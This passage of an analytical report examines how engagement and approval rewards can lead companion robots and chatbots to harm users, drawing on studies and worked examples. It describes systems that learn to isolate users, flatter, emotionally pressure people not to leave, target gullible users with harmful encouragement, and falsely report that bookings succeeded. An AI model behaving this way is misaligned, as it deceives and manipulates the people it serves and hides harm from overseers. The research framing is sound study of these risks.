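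*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's four ways that optimising a measure such as engagement can fail to produce the intended benefit, all of which could occur in a companion robot. The strategy with the highest measured engagement probably owes some of its lead to luck, so it will tend to do worse than its score (regressional). People who talk to a robot for 20 minutes a day may be happier than people who talk for five, but this is little evidence about people who talk for five hours (extremal). Contentment may make people talk more, in which case getting them to talk even more will not make them more contented (causal). A program may also exploit the difference between engagement and benefit (adversarial).

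Whether the result is useless or harmful depends on how extreme the errors in the proxy can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes this argument for AI training in general. A strategy's engagement score can be treated as its benefit plus everything else that raises engagement. If these other factors vary only a little, the highest-scoring strategies are still good ones. If they are occasionally enormous, they account for most of the highest scores, and pushing scores higher brings no further benefit or, at worst, reduces it. A robot that can produce any sentence has many more chances to hit on an extreme case than one with six speaking styles.

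### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose reward covers only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so at some point one can grow only if another shrinks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation settles, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could give up a little of it to gain a little of something rewarded and score higher, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

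The gains might outweigh the losses, but a second theorem gives conditions under which they eventually don't, and the person ends up arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, states of the world that are extreme enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. Whichever two of the four the reward covers, total value eventually falls below where it started.

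A robot competes with other people for its user's time. Suppose a woman has four free hours each evening and divides them between the robot and her friends. The value she gets from either is the square root of the hours she spends with them, so the first hour adds more than the fourth.

| Hours with the robot | Hours with friends | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.73 |
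| 4 | 0 | 2.00 |

A robot rewarded for time together would push her towards the bottom row. The first extra hour helps her, so a short trial that starts at one hour a day would find that more engagement brings more benefit.

The theorem matters less when the resource is not really scarce. A man loses little if an hour with the robot replaces an hour of television he does not much like. The omitted feature also cannot fall far if something protects it, such as a daughter who visits every Sunday regardless. What the robot displaces is a factual question, and the answer probably differs between users. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* also cites a newer proof, by Wang and Huang, that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must under-invest in qualities the measurements omit. Under-investing is a milder failure than doing harm, and it may be more likely for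 many robots.

### Rewards that can change the person

In the evening example, the woman stays the same and the robot competes for her time. A robot may also change how she responds to it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) exte​nds the Markov decision process to include this by adding the person's cognitive state, meaning whatever affects how the person evaluates the machine's actions. Each action can change that state as well as the rest of the situation.

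Systems trained on engagement usually count each click or minute as it happens, whatever the person's state of mind at the time. Carroll and colleagues show that this can reward a program for changing the person into someone who gives higher rewards. In one of their examples, a program can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first scores −100 because he dislikes it, but it makes him a believer, and he values each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, the program gets the most reward by converting him. They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change from one state of mind to another but not back. A program that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the long-run average reward is higher after it than it could ever be without it.

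In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) call the social version of this problem social reward hacking. An AI system uses social and relational cues to shape what users want and believe, which raises a short-term reward at the expense of their long-term psychological wellbeing. The reward could be longer conversations, more disclosure of personal information or better ratings. For example, the system might flatter users, which they like but which can distort their view of themselves, or use emotional appeals to keep them from ending the relationship. This can happen without anyone intending it. Kirk and colleagues think those cases may be the most worrying, because people know how to guard against a fraudster but not against a side effect of a friendly relationship.

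They also point to a possible cycle. Loneliness and poor relationships often come before strong attachment to an AI system. If the attachment then crowds out other people, it makes the user lonelier and more attached.

Carroll and colleagues themselves raise a good objection, which is that some harms drive users away and so lower the reward. Clickbait earns a click today but makes people distrust the site, so a program that plans further ahead will avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. Similarly, a robot that nags or deceives its user may lose conversations later, and one that plans further ahead would stop. The argument that an engagement reward teaches harm therefore needs a harm that keeps people talking. Isolation is a natural candidate because an isolated person has fewer alternatives to the robot.

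### A worked example of isolation

In a minimal, invented example, a user is either connected to other people or isolated each day, and the robot either chats or suggests that the user call a friend. The reward is the number of minutes the user spends with the robot that day.

| User today | Robot's strategy | Minutes | User tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | Chat | 20 | Isolated with probability 0.3, otherwise connected |
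| Connected | Suggest a call | 22 | Connected |
| Isolated | Chat | 40 | Isolated |
| Isolated | Suggest a call | 30 | Connected with probability 0.5, otherwise isolated |

A learner with a discount factor of 0 maximises only today's minutes. It suggests calls to connected users, because that yields 22 minutes rather than 20, and chats with isolated users, because that yields 40 minutes rather than 30.

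Now let the discount factor, γ, be higher. Chatting with a connected user costs 2 minutes today but has a 0.3 chance of isolating the user, who will then spend 40 minutes a day with the robot instead of 22. Those 18 extra minutes a day, starting tomorrow, have a total discounted value of 18γ/(1 − γ). Chatting therefore pays if

$$0.3 \times \frac{18\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 2$$

which is true when γ is above 2/7.4, or about 0.27. At a discount factor of 0.9 the left side is 48.6, so the robot gives up 2 minutes for an expected gain of nearly 49. It chats every day, and the user becomes isolated after 3.3 days on average. It then keeps chatting, because reconnecting the user would cost minutes both today and later.

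The table entry for chatting with a connected user ends up higher than the entry for suggesting a call, for the same reason that chatting overtook asking in the café example. Nothing in the program represents an aim to isolate anyone.

The discount here applies per day, while most of the systems above discount per turn. At MuMMER's 0.99 per turn, a reward still keeps more than 0.27 of its value after a day of 130 turns. At the 0.8 per turn that Galland and colleagues used for Camille, their museum guide, it falls below 0.27 after six turns. So a discount factor that gives substantial weight to later turns in a conversation can still give little weight to later days in a person's life, depending on how much the person talks.

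Suppose the designers notice the problem and add a bonus, b, for each day that starts with the user connected. They keep the discount factor at 0.9. An isolated user with whom the robot always chats is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400, and a connected user to whom it always suggests calls is worth (22 + b)/(1 − 0.9) = 220 + 10b. Suggesting calls to the connected user is the better choice if the 2 minutes gained today exceed the expected value of a move to isolation:

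$$2 > 0.9 \times 0.3 \times \big[400 - (220 + 10b)\big]$$

This requires a bonus of at least 17.3. For the isolated user, suggesting a call costs 10 minutes today, so the chance of reconnection must be worth more than that:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times \big[(220 + 10b) - 400\big] > 10$$

This requires a bonus of more than 20.2.

| Bonus, in minutes | With a connected user | With an isolated user |
|---|---|---|
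| Below 17.3 | Chat | Chat |
| 17.3 to 20.2 | Suggest a call | Chat |
| Above 20.2 | Suggest a call | Suggest a call |

A bonus of 15, three quarters of the robot's reward for chatting with a connected user, does not change the robot's behaviour. A bonus of 19 protects connected users but not isolated ones. Designers who tested that bonus only on people with active social lives would wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

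### Short-sighted learners neglect the isolated

Setting the discount factor to 0 removes the robot's incentive to isolate anyone but gives it no incentive to help someone who is already isolated. In the example, it never suggests a call when the user is isolated. The bonus cannot change this, because today's choice affects only whether the user starts tomorrow connected, and a discount factor of 0 gives tomorrow no weight. The designers would have to add a reward of at least 10 minutes for the suggestion itself.

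Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish a program with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because people should remain free to change their minds for good reasons. The balance is different for loneliness, since few people would want a companion robot to be indifferent to it.

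Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more refined way to remove the incentive. They call part of a situation delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's friendships would qualify. Their program can plan ahead about everything else, but it calculates future rewards as if the delicate part developed as it would under a default action. In the isolation example, the robot would get no credit for extra minutes gained by isolating someone. Like the short-sighted learner, it would therefore suggest calls to connected users and chat with isolated ones, neglecting the isolated users in the same way.

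Removing an incentive does not prevent accidents either. If chatting with a connected user earned 23 minutes instead of 20, a learner with a discount factor of 0 would chat because 23 is more than 22, and would isolate the user as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate part are unlikely to damage it. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable. The friendships of someone who is frail and rarely goes out are probably less stable.

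A learner can also end up acting as if it were far-sighted. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of programs with a discount factor of 0 and had a second program repeatedly replace the worst performers with copies of the best. The groups often learned to give up reward now for reward later, because the selection favoured behaviour that had brought more reward over time. A company that tries several versions of its robot and keeps the most used one selects in a similar way. Over the first 30 days with a user who starts out connected, a robot that always chats would average 37.8 minutes of use a day, against 22 for one that always suggests calls. The company would keep the robot that always chats, even if each robot's learning program were entirely short-sighted.

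Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy that moves each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that it cannot benefit from the effects of its earlier actions. This largely worked in their simplest tests but not in a simulated news recommender. For companion robots, it would mean moving the learning programs from home to home.

### Could today's robots learn this?

Most social robots probably could not learn to isolate someone as the far-sighted learner in the example does. Most of those in the research literature do not learn their dialogue strategies, and those that do have few strategies to choose from and little data. If a robot used Q-learning with MuMMER's learning rate of 0.1 and made one update a day, then after 100 days of chatting with an isolated user, its estimate of the value of doing so would have risen only 63 per cent of the way from 0 to its final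 value of 400.

Some theory supports the view that a robot's limited capabilities protect people. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, unless a proxy carries an enormous amount of information about what people want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will cause a catastrophe. But an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can use even a crude proxy to improve on the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. The law favours simple robots, but it guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, not that engagement is one. It also stops applying if the robot becomes more capable while its reward stays the same.

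In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how a program's capability affects its response to a flawed reward. They used nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game. In five of the nine cases, larger neural networks did worse on the true objective while scoring well on the flawed one, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. One program controlled a car that had to merge onto a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all the traffic instead of the average journey time. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast and left the passengers stuck. The flawed reward and the true objective were positively correlated in most cases, so checking for a correlation would not have ruled out the problem.

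These results partly support the objection. Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm, and in the traffic setting, programs limited to coarser actions did better on the true objective. But limiting a program to a few actions doesn't guarantee that a flawed reward will be harmless. The pandemic program could only tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions, and its reward was among the five that did harm. Pan and colleagues' programs also had plenty of simulated experience, which a robot in someone's home does not have.

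Training on simulated users could make up for the lack of data, but whether it would also teach a robot to isolate people depends on the simulation. If the simulated user is always connected, no strategy can cause isolation, and the robot in the example learns to suggest calls. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive, and they warn that this protection is fragile if developers do not know they are relying on it. A company that later switched to learning from its robots' own records would remove the protection without noticing.

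A very simple learner can also isolate people when it cannot tell who is isolated. Take a bandit with the same two options and no record of the user's situation. If it starts by choosing each option half the time, the user will be isolated on 37.5 per cent of days in the long run. The averages are then

$$\text{chat: } 0.625 \times 20 + 0.375 \times 40 = 27.5$$

$$\text{suggest: } 0.625 \times 22 + 0.375 \times 30 = 25$$

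The bandit shifts towards chatting, which isolates the user on more days and raises the reward for later chats. This reinforces the shift, even though the bandit's choices don't take future rewards into account. Krueger and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Q-learning with a discount factor of 0. In three of five runs, the program mostly chose the action that increased later rewards, because it could not observe the situation its previous action had created.

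Today's robots can easily handle a learning problem with two options and no states. The remaining obstacle is noise. If a user's daily minutes have a standard deviation of 10, the difference of 2.5 minutes is a quarter of a standard deviation. By the formula for trial sizes given earlier, detecting it takes about 250 days of each strategy, or well over a year in one home. A company that pools records from 500 homes collects that much data in a day. Pooled data would be slightly less informative than this suggests, since neighbouring days in one home resemble each other, but pooling could still cut the time needed to weeks.

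The objection is therefore convincing for a robot that learns alone in one home or meets each person briefly, but much weaker for a fleet of companion robots whose maker updates a shared policy from everyone's data. Robots that use language models to write their sentences can also choose from far more than a few actions, and developers have already observed reward hacking in language models.

### Who would stop it?

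The first safeguard is that users can stop talking to a robot they dislike. This works against strategies that annoy people, but less well against isolation, because an isolated user has more reason to keep the robot on. *Responsible Personalisation* cites a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, the robotic seal. The case shows that a person may be unwilling to give a robot up, but not that any reward caused the attachment. Kirk and colleagues argue that an AI system can effectively prevent someone from ending a relationship with it by cultivating strong emotions, even if it never asks them to stay.

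Designers and carers can also step in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that a flawed reward can keep producing benefits if people revise it often enough. Each revision must cover whatever matters most at that point. The machine must not destroy anything without gaining from it, and it must change things slowly compared with the time people take to react. In the isolation example, a carer who looked in after a week would find the user already isolated in 92 per cent of cases. Isolation in real life presumably takes much longer, which leaves more time to act but makes the change harder to notice.

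Engagement data alone would not reveal this harm. If a user becomes isolated and goes from using the robot for 20 minutes a day to 40, they look like a satisfied customer in the company's records. Someone who visits the user, or asks how often they have spoken to friends, would see the isolation. A hard rule that the robot must regularly suggest calling other people would help even if nobody noticed the problem.

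A better objective may not make such supervision unnecessary. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count when a person changes, including those the person started with, those they ended up with and those they would have had without the machine. Every one either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that it often left the machine unable to act. One of the more cautious ones permits a policy only if the person would prefer it to no intervention in every state of mind they might reach. The robot in the example would have to satisfy both the connected user, who may dread becoming isolated, and the isolated one, who may by then prefer the robot's company to a phone call.

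## What chatbots show, and whether it applies to robots

The shopping-centre trial with Sota covered about 1,900 encounters. In spring 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Companies that run chatbots can therefore detect effects that a robot study would miss. They have also tried rewarding chatbots for keeping users talking and for getting their approval, the two rewards that cause most concern in robots.

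Chatbots are also relevant because many social robots now use the same language models to speak. Even if a robot's maker writes its dialogue policy by hand and uses no rewards, the company that built the language model has already used rewards to train it.

### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

Chai is an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a small model on Chai's records to predict whether a user would answer a given message. In the simplest version, a message counted as a success if the user answered it and as a failure if it was the last in the conversation. This scoring would count a kind "good night" to a tired user as a failure and a taunt that drew an angry answer as a success. The chatbot then wrote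 several possible replies at each turn, and the app sent the one that the model predicted was most likely to be answered.

Irvine and colleagues used a filter to select among the chatbot's replies, leaving the chatbot unchanged. This is not reinforcement learning, but it favours the same kind of reply. They randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without the filter. The filter made conversations up to 70 per cent longer and raised the share of new users who came back on later days by more than 30 per cent. The researchers did not measure whether people felt any better, since they considered engagement and entertainment the critical properties to optimise.

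Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, used reinforcement learning and changed the model's weights. Their simulated user is a language model trained on conversations between players and characters in an online game. After each message from the chatbot, it gives a probability P that the player would end the chat, and the reward is

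$$R = 1 - \min(1,\ 2\alpha P)$$

The number α rises from 1 to about 1.2 during training, which makes the simulated user gradually harder to please. A 10 per cent chance of ending the chat gives a reward of 0.8 at the start of training and 0.76 at the end, and a chance of 50 per cent or more gives 0. A message's own reward makes up 30 per cent of its score. The rest is the average reward at the ends of several simulated continuations, which run up to five turns ahead. A message can therefore score well by setting up something that keeps the player chatting later.

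The best model's conversations with the simulated user grew from 3.9 to 5.2 turns. Five human testers then held 20 conversations with each version, without knowing which was which. Their conversations grew from 4.53 to 4.95 turns, but they rated the new version no more engaging than the old one (2.77 out of 4, compared with 2.79). A language model used as a judge did rate it more engaging. With only five testers, these differences are uncertain, but nothing here suggests that people talked longer because they enjoyed it more.

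Peng and colleagues warn that a chatbot may prolong a conversation by asking meaningless repetitive questions, giving directive responses or otherwise forcing the user to stay. Their instructions to the model forbid phrases such as "Wait" and "Don't rush" when they are used to keep the user in the conversation. However, the reward does not penalise such tactics unless they make the simulated user more likely to leave.

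They did not measure whether users benefited. In one of their sample conversations, a player who has worked overtime all week wishes that the world would blow up. The trained chatbot replies sympathetically and, a few turns later, explains how to look busy at work. This may have cheered the player up, but the reward would have been just as high if it hadn't, and zero if the player had left the chat to get some sleep.

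For an assistant that people use to get things done, long conversations may be a bad sign. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify the messages in a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 83 per cent of messages after the fifth turn, users were trying again to get what they had already asked for, with corrections or clarifications. Only about 1 per cent of all messages expressed praise or satisfaction. Long conversations in that collection mostly involved people who had not yet got what they wanted, like the drivers who had to answer too many questions to hear a song.

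### Training a chatbot to be liked

Approval seems a safer reward than conversation length, because users can withhold it from a chatbot that wastes their time. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when some users approve of things that harm them. The researchers repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

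In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and who approved of replies that supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another setting, it had to book a ticket with software that always failed, for users who disliked hearing about errors. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip. Before this training, the models had all gone through safety training and behaved well almost all the time in most of the settings.

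Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2 per cent. The background information about these users included hints that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

A small calculation shows why such a policy wins and why it is hard to notice. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement +1 and sensible advice −1, and everyone else does the opposite. The average ratings are then as follows.

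| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | −0.96 |
| Advise everyone sensibly | 0.96 |
| Encourage only the susceptible 2 per cent | 1.00 |

Targeting raises the average by just 0.04, but a learning program can still discover the strategy. A company that watched only average satisfaction would see a slight improvement. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

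Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

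No real users took part, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training rewarded only the next one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues extended this to as many as ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The experiments therefore show quick tricks for winning approval but do not test whether a chatbot would slowly isolate someone.

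OpenAI encountered a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

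OpenAI had changed several things at once, so this does not prove that the ratings caused the flattery, but it is strong evidence that ordinary product testing can miss such a problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The company has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to let such concerns block a launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

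Later research found that the problem extended beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The Decoder reports that users still preferred the flattering models. A reward based on user preference would therefore have favoured the models that made people less willing to repair conflicts.

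### What happens to the people who use them

Several experiments have tested whether chatbots reduce loneliness, and the results depend a good deal on when researchers ask. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week of use, people consistently felt less lonely just after a conversation, largely because the chatbot made them feel heard. But *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which texting a randomly chosen peer every day reduced loneliness over time and worked better than talking to a highly supportive chatbot.

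These results are compatible, because a conversation can comfort someone for an evening without making them less lonely in the long run. But they create a problem for reward design. If the reward were based on how users said they felt after each conversation, the AI companion would receive a high reward every evening, even if users' loneliness never changed.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Compared with freely chosen topics, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness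 but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

The best-known result of this experiment is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment also cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would have been without it.

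*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025) reports on the same experiment and also includes an automated analysis of more than three million ordinary conversations. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average over all users would therefore be a poor guide to the people most likely to become attached.

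A survey of users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, found a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the research, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Fewer than 12 per cent of the 1,131 people surveyed said they used the service mainly for companionship, but about half described a character as a friend, companion or romantic partner. More intense use initially appeared to go with higher wellbeing, but it went with lower wellbeing among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, especially if they had come for companionship. People more willing to share sensitive personal information also tended to have lower wellbeing.

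Diyi Yang, whose laboratory did the research, concludes that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. A survey cannot establish that the chatbot was the cause, because people who are already unhappy have more to confide and perhaps fewer people to tell. The correlation is worrying for reward design whichever way the causation runs, because intimate disclosure looks like deep engagement. A program rewarded for engagement would therefore score well with users who are doing badly and would receive no signal that anything was wrong.

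Companion apps have also discouraged people from ending conversations. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes from six popular companion apps. About two in five used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as a plain farewell. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

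The experiments show that these tactics work, but not how the apps came to use them. The apps could have learned them through an engagement reward, a designer could have written them into the character, or the language model could have picked them up from fiction. The reward is the source only in the first case, but rewarding a program for conversation turns would reinforce the tactics in all three.

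### What a body adds

A physical robot usually makes a stronger impression than a character on a screen. *Responsible Personalisation* cites a review of 65 studies which found that people view an agent more favourably, and can perform better on a task, when the agent has a physical body. Children felt more empathy for a physical robot than for its on-screen version. In healthcare settings, people trusted a robot more than a tablet and were more likely to follow its instructions. In another study, students learned more from a personalised tutor when it was a robot in the room than when it was a voice or an image.

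If people are more likely to do what a robot asks, they may be more likely to take their medication and also more likely to stay when it asks them not to leave. A robot's body would then strengthen the effects of whatever behaviour the reward trains. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports that an emotionally intelligent chatbot improved people's own mental health but drew them away from their offline relationships. Both effects were stronger when augmented reality made the companion appear to be in the room. But participants were imagining these situations, so the study is weak evidence of what people would do after months with a real robot.

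The evidence on trust is mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* also cites one study that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual version, and another that found none between a robot and a smart speaker. In the first, people trusted the robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. In the second, people were more willing to continue with the robot than with the speaker after the device made mistakes. Perhaps a body affects how long people put up with a machine more than how much they trust it. If so, length of use would be an even less reliable sign of benefit with a robot than with a chatbot.

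These comparisons mostly set a robot against a screen or a speaker doing the same job. Choosing between a companion robot and a chatbot is different, because people can carry the chatbot on their phone all day, while the robot stays at home.

### Do people become attached to robots?

van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, measured attachment among 14 residents of two retirement villages in England, aged 61 to 90. A Pepper robot told them about the seven wonders of the ancient and modern worlds in eight sessions over four weeks. Most reported low to medium attachment, and attachment did not rise significantly between the fourth session and the end. This is mildly reassuring, since the researchers had expected it to grow.

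But two of the 14 participants became highly attached, and both already were when the researchers first measured attachment. Sessions lasted five to eight minutes, so they had talked for only about half an hour by then. With so few participants, the true share of people who become highly attached could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 43 per cent.

The robot also did very little to encourage attachment. A hidden operator controlled when it continued. When a resident shared a happy memory of Greece, it said that this sounded nice and went on with the lesson. A robot that had learned to keep people talking would ask about the memory and bring it up again the following week. The low average is therefore weak evidence that people would form little attachment to such a robot.

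A questionnaire may not capture how people would feel about losing a robot either. Four participants said afterwards that they would miss Pepper, and two of them had scored low on attachment. Some attachment may also be harmless or welcome. The residents who thought Pepper's displays of emotion were deceptive also thought them acceptable, because without them the robot would have seemed too much like a machine. Attachment becomes a problem when the robot displaces other people or losing it is distressing. The study did not measure displacement, and everyone had the chance to see Pepper again.

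### Does it help that a robot is obviously a machine?

A robot's motors, visible joints and often awkward voice might remind people not to take its affection seriously. Research on text conversations offers some support for this. Kleinert (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that people felt closer to an AI than to a human stranger in emotional conversations, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. A robot like Pepper is obviously not a person, so a first conversation with one may create less closeness than the most striking chatbot results suggest.

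Knowing that something is a machine does not seem to protect people from flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, it made no difference whether participants knew the advice came from an AI, or whether the advice had a neutral, machine-like tone. If this holds for robots, visible machinery might limit how close people feel to a robot without making them less ready to accept its praise.

### Few actions, little data and other people in the room

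A short menu of strategies limits the harm that a bad reward can do, but what is on the menu matters more than how long it is. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained a program to persuade people to give to a charity by choosing among 27 strategies, one of which was to praise the user. A separate program found suitable sentences in recorded human conversations. This is close to how many robots divide the work, although the system has no body. The reward was, in effect,

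$$R = 0.4A + 0.4D - 0.2C$$

where A measures agreement to donate, D the size of the donation and C whether the user has a change of mind. At each turn the program also estimates the user's personality from what they have just said, so it can use different strategies on different people.

In simulated conversations, estimating personality raised the program's total reward, and the penalty for a change of mind reduced the number of people who backed out. The program could avoid that penalty by asking only people who really want to give or by making it harder for people to change their minds, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. A robot could run this program without writing its own sentences, but the study did not show that real people would donate more.

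A robot that learns by itself has a stronger protection, because it collects data slowly. Irvine and colleagues found that their filter lengthened conversations more when it had more data, by 9 per cent with about 125,000 examples and by about 50 per cent with 24 million. If ElliQ supplied one example from each of the 55 daily interactions its maker advertises, one home would need more than six years to produce 125,000. Pooling records from many homes would remove most of this protection, and a robot needs no data of its own if it uses a language model that has already learned from millions of chatbot users.

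Other people may also notice what a robot is doing. A phone conversation is private, but a teacher, carer or daughter can hear a robot plead with someone not to leave. This is probably an important safeguard in schools and care homes, but a much weaker one for ElliQ, which is meant for people who live alone. It also works better against offensive remarks than pleasant ones, since a visitor who heard the robot agree with everything the user said might only think they got on well.

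### What carries over to robots

Flattery is the chatbot problem most likely to carry over to robots, because it can come with the language model. If the model endorses whatever people do, a harmless reward for the robot's own dialogue strategy will not remove the flattery. The robot's maker can test the model on its own by giving it descriptions of conflicts and comparing its replies with people's, as Cheng and colleagues did.

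Longer conversations with robots probably aren't necessarily better ones either. Peng and colleagues' testers talked for longer without finding the chatbot more engaging. Novikova and colleagues' participants thought less of a Pepper robot when they needed more turns to complete the same tasks. There is no obvious reason why a physical body would make the number of turns a better measure of quality.

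Whether a robot would learn to treat susceptible people differently depends on its design. It would need to recognise them, have something harmful to say to them, and have enough data to learn that saying it increases its reward. A robot that tracks few features of its users and chooses from a fixed menu of responses fails at least one of these conditions, while a fleet of companion robots with memory, a language model and a shared policy could meet all three. Developers could test such a policy on simulated users before release if they included a few susceptible ones and examined their conversations separately.

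The chatbot findings on loneliness and dependence need to be tested with robots. People usually seek out a chatbot, but a relative or a care provider may choose a robot for someone, and an 85-year-old with ElliQ may differ in many ways from a typical user of Character.AI. A robot can also start a conversation when the person would otherwise have sat in silence, or when they were about to ring a friend. The effects could be better or worse than those of chatbots, and the existing evidence does not show which. Researchers could randomly assign people to use the same language model in a robot or on a phone, and compare loneliness, attachment and contact with others over several months. They should report the results for people with few social contacts separately, because the chatbot survey found a positive link between use and wellbeing overall but a negative one for that group.

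## Can wellbeing be measured soon enough to serve as a reward?

Loneliness changes too slowly to serve as a reward after every exchange, which is one reason designers use proxies such as engagement. Whether any measure of wellbeing could replace these proxies depends on how fast it changes and how accurately people report it.

### Four aspects of wellbeing

Wellbeing covers several things that change at different speeds, and psychologists have standard questionnaires for each. The intervals in this table are rough guides.

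| Aspect | Common questionnaire | What people report | Practical interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | Positive and Negative Affect Schedule | How strongly they feel each of 20 emotions | Several times a day, if shortened |
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they feel, for example, left out | Every few weeks |
| Life satisfaction | Satisfaction with Life Scale | How far they agree with five statements about their life as a whole | Every month or two |
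| Functioning | WHO Disability Assessment Schedule | How hard they found tasks such as washing and housework in the past 30 days | Monthly |

Only mood changes fast enough to serve as a reward for a single conversation, and it can give a different result from slower measures such as life satisfaction. When the economist Andreas Knabe and colleagues compared employed and unemployed people in Germany, the unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives but enjoyed their days about as much, partly because they did not spend time at work. A robot rewarded for mood could similarly fill someone's afternoons with pleasant chat without helping with their larger problems.

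### How much a weekly rating can teach

Suppose a robot picks one of two strategies at random each week, and its user rates their wellbeing every Sunday. One strategy is better by 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a small effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the formula for trial sizes given earlier requires

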